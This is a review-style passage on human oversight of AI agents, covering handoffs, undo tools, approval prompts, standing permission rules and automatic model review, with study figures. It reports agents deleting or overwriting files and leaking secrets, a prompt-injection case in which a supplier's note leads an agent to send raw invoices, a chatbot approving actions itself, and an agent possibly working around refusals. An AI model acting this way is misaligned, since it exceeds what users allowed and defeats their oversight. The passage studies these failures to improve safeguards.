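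When a person hands control back, the agent needs to find out what they changed. Magentic-UI relies on the person to report their changes, while CowPilot, another web agent, adds the person's actions to its own history when it resumes. Even then, it may be unclear what the agent should do with a change. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) examines when users expect an agent to adopt their edits, carry on independently, or leave part of the work to them. If the museum buyer adds a child's ticket by hand, the agent has to decide whether the train tickets should include the child too.

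People who take over from an agent don't always hand control back, so *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often they do, as a handback rate. It also measures the ratio of human steps to agent steps, which is 0.25 for a run with five human steps and 20 agent steps. A high ratio with a low handback rate would suggest that people are finishing the job themselves. They may prefer to, or the agent may be unable to pick up where they left off.

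### What happened when people used them

The same 12 people tried Magentic-UI and attempted the aquarium task, so their comments add detail to that study but are not independent support for it. Many took over because the agent was slow or had made a mistake. It gave one participant Monday prices after they had asked for a weekend day, and searched for another's hotel in a blog post. Others took over to explore something that interested them, or because they didn't want to give the agent personal information. Better models should reduce takeovers caused by slowness or mistakes, but not those motivated by curiosity or privacy.

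Ten participants changed the plan during a run, with mixed success. One complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and run the task again from there, especially when a mistake had happened while they were looking elsewhere and it was too late to pause. One participant said that having to watch throughout "defeats the whole purpose", and most people who use an agent will sometimes notice a mistake too late to pause.

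Mozannar and colleagues also used simulated users to test how much occasional help improves an agent's accuracy. They gave Magentic-UI, running on GPT-4o, 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and calculating. The agent answered 30.3 percent correctly on its own. With a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question, it answered 51.9 percent correctly, though it asked that user for help in only 10 percent of tasks. With a simulated user that ran on a stronger model but had no solution plans, it answered 42.6 percent correctly.

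These gains may be weak evidence about steering. The simulated user also supplied the answer whenever Magentic-UI failed to give one, which happened in 18 percent of tasks in the version with solution plans. The score rose by 21.6 points, so those answers could account for most of the increase. Real users seldom have a written solution, but they can step in without being asked. The simulated users could not, so Mozannar and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound.

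### Noticing in time

Watching the agent helps, but the screen layout can make this difficult. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that push visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the dark pattern when they supervised the agent. But with a split screen like Magentic-UI's, they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions.

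Alarms can reduce how much a person has to watch an agent. Kumar and colleagues used alarms from CURA, their monitor for failing runs, to decide when a leading model should step in. The model stepped in on 38 runs and recovered 23 of the 70 failures. A person answering the same alarms would have to work out what the agent had been doing, perhaps after an hour spent on something else.

Mittal and colleagues propose that interfaces track the user's "mandate", their expectations for how the agent should carry out the task. The user would then oversee changes to the mandate instead of approving each action. For the flight-booking agent, switching from the company account to a personal card would need the traveller's attention, but opening another page of flights would not.

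### Four oversight strategies compared

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four whole strategies, instead of single controls, in a study with 48 participants on the live web. The strategies differ in delegation structure, which is how the person hands over the work, and engagement level, which is how closely they take part. For instance, two people who agree on the same plan with an agent have delegated in the same way, but if one then watches every step and the other leaves, their engagement levels differ.

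The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than it affected how well they corrected them. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening as much once such an action was visible.

Both effects matter to the final result. If a run contains n problematic actions and the person corrects a share r of them, the number left uncorrected is:

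n × (1 − r)

Suppose an agent takes four problematic actions and the person corrects a quarter of them, leaving three. If a plan halves the number of such actions and the person still corrects a quarter, 1.5 are left. Without the plan, the person would have to correct 62.5 percent to get the same result. These numbers are invented, but they show why preventing mistakes can help more than adding another button when people are poor at catching them.

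The result seems to conflict with the experiment by He and colleagues, in which people who edited sound plans made them worse, but the two studies measured different things. A plan can keep an agent away from unwanted actions without making it more likely to finish the task. Another difference is that the earlier experiment used simulated errands rather than live websites.

According to the participants' accounts, whether they intervened often depended not only on having a control but also on recognizing, during the run, that a risky moment needed their judgment. Chen and colleagues conclude that designers should try to make these moments noticeable rather than simply involve people as much as possible. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The strategies differed most clearly in trust, and those differences depended on the context.

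### How developers oversee coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of oversight work:

- **A priori control:** setting limits and giving general instructions before assigning a task.
- **Co-planning:** working out a plan with the agent and dividing the task into small parts.
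- **Real-time monitoring:** following the agent's actions or reasoning and stepping in when necessary.
- **Post hoc review:** reading, testing and correcting the finished work.

The developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work afterward and rarely monitored agents in real time. Those who did usually skimmed the log. Some relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that real-time monitoring was rare because the tasks were small, so agents finished them quickly and the results were easy to test.

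Two participants described correcting an agent in the middle of a run as inefficient and unreliable. One said that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", so they stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting a task that takes a few minutes loses little work, but restarting after several hours would lose much more. Each time the agent fixed something after a run, developers felt they had to review all the code again in case it had changed other parts.

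Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and all were experienced with agents. Their habits may not be typical, but people with less experience would probably find monitoring harder.

### Does experience improve supervision?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

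Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting, which would make their supervision better targeted. Alternatively, people may get used to the agent and stop checking. The technology news site The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their rate of intervention almost doubled, but they still let the agent finish about ten turns out of eleven.

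Some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if users got no better at supervising. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, but once they turn approval off, they have to interrupt the agent instead. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who reached 750 sessions within about five months averaged roughly five a day, and people who distrusted the agent may have given up long before reaching that total.

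The reasons for interrupting partly support Anthropic's view. The most common reason, at 32 percent of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5 percent when the user changed the requirements. People can react to a slow agent without following its work, which would fit the rough signs of trouble that the interviewed developers used.

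There is better evidence that people approve actions out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. If new users were approving most actions by reflex, those who later turned approval off gave up less supervision than it seems. That would make the rise in interruptions somewhat more encouraging, but it wouldn't show that people interrupt at the right moments. To find that out, we would need to know how many harmful actions users let through and whether that number falls with experience. The February figures also describe an older product, since most new sessions now start with automatic review.

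The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to intervene, and one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes, which few people would watch in full. The agent's own questions give users some other chances to steer it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have asked at the right moments.

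### Undo

Undo lets a person reverse a mistake they did not see happen. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show how often people need it and don't have it. They analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents overwrote files in 44 percent of those cases, deleted them in 39 percent, and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17 percent. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, which the same symbol stands for.

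In the public reports that made clear when users noticed the harm, 83 percent noticed it immediately. Yet 40 percent of cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable, and another 29 percent took considerable effort to repair. For the people who wrote these reports, being unable to undo the damage was a bigger problem than noticing it late. Public reports can't show how often agents damage files, however, and they probably over-represent severe, obvious damage.

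Existing undo features do not cover every change an agent makes. According to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding a Claude Code session restores files that the agent edited directly, but not files it changed by running shell commands. Version-control software does not track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, and an agent can delete the saved history.

Zhong and colleagues propose putting undo into the filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, because every change to a file passes through it. Suppose an agent using their system, YoloFS, changes the rent in cell B7 of the household budget from 1,200 to 1,350. YoloFS copies the budget to a separate store and makes the change there, so the agent sees the new rent while the original file stays the same. At the end of the session, the person gets a list of files that the agent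 added, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes, which the agent can't do itself.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent what the command changed. If a code cleanup tool deletes two documents, the agent can return to the previous snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version in case going back was a mistake. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the person before the agent opens files in sensitive places.

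To test this, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, without being told to look for it. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job. A script in one of these tasks copied a folder of source code to a new location and then deleted the original. The user could still reject these changes at the end.

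On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 decisions per task from the user, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rates were almost the same. OpenAI's Codex also needed 0.4.

No human reviewers took part in these tests, so we don't know whether anyone would have rejected the three harmful changes. The projects for the 11 tasks had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. In a large project, the final list could be as hard to check as a full trace. Undo still depends on someone checking the changes, but they can do it later, when the agent may already have repaired some of the damage.

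If an undo restores only the files, an agent that continues working may act as if the discarded changes still existed, because they remain in its record of the session. If the undo also returns the record to its earlier state, the agent may repeat its mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both, but keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use.

### What undo cannot reach

Some actions can't be undone. Once someone has read an email or stolen a password, nothing can make them forget it. A deleted file is gone if no other copy exists. Payments can sometimes be reversed, but only if the other party cooperates.

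*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes three operations that people call rollback: correcting a stored fact, compensating for a partly completed task, and reversing an effect in the outside world. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any form of rollback, and reversing outside effects is the rarest.

Some systems record a compensating action for each change they make to an outside service. For the museum tickets, this would be a refund request. But as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its review of such systems, this works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. The museum may refuse a refund, and even if it grants one, the time slot the buyer wanted may have since sold out.

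Rolling back can add to the damage. If the connection fails just after the agent pays, the agent may not know whether the payment went through. If it returns to the checkout page and tries again, it could buy the tickets twice. It is safer to treat the payment as uncertain until the museum's or the bank's records show what happened.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of nearly a million actions by agents using its models were irreversible. If such actions were spread evenly and independently, a run of 100 actions would still have a better than even chance of including one:

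1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

Actions that can't be undone are probably concentrated in certain jobs. An agent that edits code may go for days without taking one, while an agent that answers customers' emails takes one with every reply. People can rely on undo for most of the coding agent's work, but they have to check the email agent's replies before it sends them.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

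All these controls depend on the person being able to use them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with agents erodes that ability. They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about the current situation, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in.

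With agents, people also have to follow a long stream of actions while pursuing their own goal, and many approve requests without much thought. Mitchell and colleagues worry that if developers train models on these approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the models will learn to produce more of it. That would make careful supervision even harder.

One reply is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another reply is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that people need critical skills to use an explanation, and that no display can fix exhaustion or a lack of expertise. A third reply is that better-aligned models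 will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues consider this unproven, and add that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes.

Much of their evidence is indirect, including research on older forms of automation, developers' accounts of their boredom, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Anthropic's figures count against the simplest version of the argument, that people intervene less as they gain experience. But people can interrupt more often and still understand less of the work. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent "quite a bit of time" on a change as small as a font size because an agent had written the code. That developer could easily have rolled the code back but would have struggled to take over.

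Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do some of the work without AI, take enforced breaks, and share long supervision jobs with others. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its supervisor catches them. Repeating this test with the same people over several months would reveal whether they are getting worse at supervising, which the interviews and the usage data cannot show.

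## Deciding what the agent may do: approval prompts, standing rules and automatic review

Pausing an agent or undoing its work depends on someone noticing a problem. Permissions apply before the agent acts, so they matter most for actions that can't be undone.

### One deletion under three designs

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to free up space in a shared project. The agent proposes a command that would delete a folder called old-results. The folder mostly contains the researcher's own leftover files, but it also holds a colleague's only copy of some measurements.

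With an approval prompt, the agent stops and shows the researcher the command, with buttons to allow or refuse it. The researcher decides on the spot, using the text of the prompt and what they know about the folder. If they read the folder's name before they click, they may remember that the colleague uses it.

The researcher sets a standing rule in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for a whole class of actions, such as deleting files. When the agent proposes the command, the software classifies it and applies the rule. "Allow" lets the agent delete the folder without notice, "never" blocks the command, and "ask" produces an approval prompt. The researcher set the rule without knowing about this particular folder, and the software can also put an action in the wrong class. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used a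 model to sort the functions of various programs by their consequences, then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14 percent of the functions they should have blocked, and stopped 4 percent of those they should have let through.

With automatic review, a second model decides whether the agent may act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this system in the company's coding agent. Actions that only read or search go ahead without review, as do edits to files inside the project, which version control can usually reverse. Most other actions, including the command to delete the folder, go to the reviewing model. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to approve something it should block. It also doesn't read the contents of files or the results of commands, which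 might contain hostile instructions. The reviewer first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower check of whatever the first one flagged. If it blocks the deletion, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the person.

Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised, so the reviewer may block the deletion because the researcher never named the folder. But it would not see a file listing that shows that the colleague owns the measurements.

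| Design | Who decides | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The person | Just before the action | The prompt, and what the person knows about the task |
| Standing rule | The person | Before the task | The kind of action |
| Automatic review | A model | Just before the action | The request, the agent's actions so far and a list of things to block |

Products combine these designs. Claude Code applies the user's rules before it consults the automatic reviewer, but ignores rules so broad that they would allow almost any command.

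### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic bases its case for automatic review partly on the fact that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of prompts. The same product's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, so they are evidently willing to refuse it. This contrast doesn't show that they read prompts carelessly, because plans are longer, come up less often and give people more to disagree with.

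The approval rate by itself is weak evidence of how well someone reviews prompts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts concern dangerous actions. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99 percent, while someone who approves every prompt without reading it would score 100 percent. A person who approves 97 percent refuses 30 prompts, which could include all 10 of the dangerous ones or none.

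Users' settings are better evidence that prompts wear people out. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off altogether.

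To measure how many dangerous actions people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew it as a coding study and worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

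The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Automatic review blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Testers refused the command about 17 percent of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of the time after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The table applies these rates to the ten dangerous prompts. Its last column assumes that the reviewer refuses no harmless commands.

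| Reviewer | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions let through, of 10 | Share of all 1,000 prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 9.5 | 99.95% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 8.6 | 99.86% |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 8.3 | 99.83% |
| Automatic review | 89% | 1.1 | 99.11% |

Automatic review lets through about an eighth as many dangerous actions as the average tester does, but the approval rates in the last column differ by less than one percentage point.

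The testers would have added little as a second check. Automatic review missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and people guarding their own files may look more closely. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people and doesn't show the same person getting worse. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from its staff's sessions, Anthropic found that automatic review blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block about four of the 990 harmless actions in the example.

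Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so some of this difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

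### What happens when people write the rules

Standing rules could avoid approval fatigue, because people make each decision once, before they have seen any prompts. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions that included a trip to the airport. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride, were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the person's private messages and posting publicly about the trip.

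One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and asked the person about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

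| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The time saved by standing rules was not statistically reliable once the time spent setting them was counted. Yan recruited over half of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. But among the 16 people from the original random assignment, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

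Standing rules did badly mainly because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". As a result, 199 of the group's 245 cases of overreach still led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Another 15 went ahead under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

Yan describes this as a gap between stating a preference and committing to a rule. A preference can concern a single case, such as not wanting the assistant to buy a lounge pass, while a rule has to decide cases the person hasn't seen yet. Before the simulated day, participants said what the assistant should do in two examples from each category. In 22 instances, someone answered "allow" to both or "never" to both, but the person set the matching rule in only 11 of them. Participants also departed from their stated preferences, later approving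 24 of the 56 prompts they received about actions they had said the assistant should never take.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A "never" rule on spending would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. According to the setup screen, "never" would block that kind of action for the rest of the session without asking, so "ask" was the only way to refuse some cases and allow others. This doesn't fully explain the results for private information, where 23 of 35 people chose "ask" even though every action was overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked nothing useful. However, they couldn't have known that in advance.

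People may also hesitate to set a rule if they fear being stuck with it. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 research proposals in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. A rule that blocked messages to strangers with one exception might be easier to accept than a complete ban. Yan suggests that software could propose such narrow rules after several similar decisions and let the person confirm them.

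People with standing rules approved 67 percent of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40 percent for people who judged every action. This difference is harder to explain. The prompts shown to people with standing rules were not a random selection, because "never" rules had already blocked some actions. But even counting those blocked actions, 60 percent of the overreach in this group went ahead. People who have set rules may assume that anything still reaching them has already passed a check, though Yan did not test this explanation.

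The model in the automatic-review group flagged every case of overreach, and people then approved 46 percent of them. If the model had blocked the actions it flagged, as Claude Code's reviewer does, instead of asking people about them, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

### Why people refused more in one study than the other

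People who judged every action in Yan's study approved 40 percent of the overreaching ones, while Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands. One would expect the higher approval rate in Yan's study, where most of the overreaching actions were mild and some were arguably helpful. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight. Without that action, the group's approval rate falls to 32 percent.

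The wording was probably part of the reason. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", while Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger from the text of a command. Yan also told participants, "Your job is to make decisions as it acts", so answering prompts was their whole task, whereas for Anthropic's testers the prompts interrupted a coding session.

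Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous prompt, sometimes after more than 50 ordinary ones. However, the number of prompts in a session can't explain most of the gap, because even testers who saw the dangerous prompt early approved it about 83 percent of the time. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or paid little attention because they had nothing to lose.

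Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once, they can't show how much each difference matters. They do suggest that approval rates depend heavily on the situation, so neither 40 nor 86 percent is a general measure of how well people review agents.

### How developers decide

In late 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked developers how they handle permission requests in their own work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, they interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster.

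Among the developers, 77 percent said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the poor results of Anthropic's testers are a reason to doubt that half of developers read as carefully as they think.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and compared how they review code with how they approve actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among the others, the figure was 67 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully may therefore still miss an action that leaves no trace in the code,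 such as reading a password file.

The 61 percent figure is less worrying than it sounds because it includes anyone who often approved even one kind of action without close review. For any single kind, the share ranged from 21 percent, for reading secrets and other sensitive files, to 36 percent, for using the internet or connected tools. Quick approval can also be reasonable when the action is familiar and harmless.

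Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. This seems to conflict with what Salerno's participants said about slowing down for risky requests, but a developer can worry about agents in general and still not recognise the risk in a particular request. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that this is because the changes give them something concrete to check.

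### Prompts that state consequences

An action can look harmless in an approval prompt when the danger comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

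Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first kind of prompt briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but also stated the consequence, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor.

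| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, by an adjusted 7.9 points compared with the log, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, which would keep people alert. In ordinary use, nearly every request is safe, so people may stop reading the consequence just as they stop reading commands.

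The software also has to determine what a command will do before it can state the consequence, and the command's text may not be enough. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a common command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. What the command deletes depends on a file in the project, so it removes only the build files in one project but the source code and its history in another.

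A system called Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what it changes, what it reads and whether it tries to connect to the network. A reviewing model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request, then keeps or discards the result. In tasks where an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files, harm occurred 7.8 percent of the time with Caper and 35.3 to 94.1 percent with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0 percent of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

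Caper's reviewer is a model, and nobody has tested whether the same report would help people decide. The report would at least be more useful to show in an approval prompt than the command. For the researcher's shared project, it could list the measurements among the files that would disappear. It is less useful for an email, because it can show the attempt to connect but not what happens after the message is sent.

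### Fewer prompts, and prompts that show what can be reversed

Better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 prompts would take more than nine hours, about twice as long as with the short description. Few people would put up with that, so prompts that state consequences are practical only if most actions don't trigger one. Wu, Wermke and colleagues propose sorting actions into three tiers: low-risk actions go ahead, risky ones need approval, and some are never allowed. If only 50 of the 1,000 actions needed approval, reading their prompts would take about 28 minutes.

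Salerno and colleagues' survey suggests where the boundaries might go. Almost all respondents (98 percent) were more willing to grant permissions that only let the agent read, but 62 percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, so a read-only tier would still need an exception for such data. Fifty-six percent would never give an agent administrator rights. Fewer (23 percent) would never let it delete anything, though 69 percent were less willing to allow deletion.

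A fixed set of tiers won't suit everyone. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers how independently agents worked on 11 development activities, differences between developers explained 28 percent of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2 percent. They recommend that teams agree on permissions instead of leaving them to each person's habits. Software could also learn permissions from past approvals, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline. If the researcher has clicked "allow" on 40 deletions without reading them, the software should not treat those clicks as permission to carry out the 41st automatically.

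Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action and how. Deleting a folder that has a backup is less serious than deleting the only copy, though the command may be identical. Yan suggests letting reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown, during which the user can cancel them. The interface could then use prompts mainly for actions that people can't undo.

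An automatic reviewer should not approve an action the user didn't want just because it can be undone. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex sometimes made this mistake. It rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, but approved 16 of them. Its written reasons for 15 of those approvals mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

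### What a model doesn't know

Automatic review did well in Anthropic's experiment on clearly dangerous commands. Yang and colleagues tested a harder case, in which an ordinary action is wrong because of a limit the user never stated. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention this. The agent proposes deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approves.

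Yang and colleagues ran three coding agents on 128 tasks of this kind, which the benchmark's designers had made deliberately ambiguous. The automatic reviewers approved 54 percent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 percent in Qwen Code and 93 percent in Codex. They also blocked 10 to 37 percent of permitted actions. More capable reviewing models did not consistently help. Decisions also varied when the same model reviewed the same actions again. Claude Code's reviewer judged a set of 24 out-of-scope actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

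Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one statement of limits to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files owned by Alex that belonged to the login component. They had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Allowed actions blocked, before and after |
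|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The out-of-scope figures are based on 24 actions for Claude Code, 84 for Codex and 35 for Qwen Code. The Codex figure is a range because Yang and colleagues ran its comparison twice. When the agents themselves started again with the limits in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

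A standing rule may therefore work better as a short statement of limits than as "allow", "ask" or "never". Such a statement settles cases in advance without ruling out a whole category, and both the agent and the reviewer can apply it. But Yang and colleagues wrote their statements from the answer key, so every statement was complete. Real users often leave out limits because they don't think of them until something goes wrong. The researcher who wanted to free up space might not have thought to add "but leave my colleague's files alone".

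Judging consent is also difficult for a model. In Anthropic's earlier test, automatic review missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, the reviewer might take a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user could clear this up in a second if they were asked and read the question.

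People can also lose track of who is approving an agent's actions. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes approved actions itself. It created an email draft without asking, and users could prevent this only by blocking the action or disconnecting the tool. Codex had a clear switch for automatic review, but it covered every tool in a session, so users could not let the model approve file edits while keeping the decision on emails for themselves.

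Refusals can be just as unclear. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Automatic review makes this uncertainty more common, because the agent is supposed to look for another way to do the task when the reviewer blocks an action. Salerno and colleagues want people to be able to refuse a whole approach as well as a single action, so that "don't do anything that needs my password" is a different instruction from "don't read my password file".

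How much a person gives up by letting a model decide depends on how well they were deciding before. Someone who reads every prompt loses control, and Anthropic accepts that automatic review is arguably a step backwards for them. Anthropic also still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who approves by reflex loses little protection, except the chance to notice something only they would recognise, such as a colleague's folder. Showing people only a few serious prompts should help them concentrate, but it won't make them reliable. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made only 12 decisions, with the consequences in front of them, and still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

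## Whether one interface can have all three properties: the case of the text terminal

In a text terminal, a person types commands and the computer prints the output below them. Most people stopped using terminals when windows and menus arrived. De Masi argues that the terminal now has, by default, the properties people and agents need from a shared interface.

### De Masi's argument

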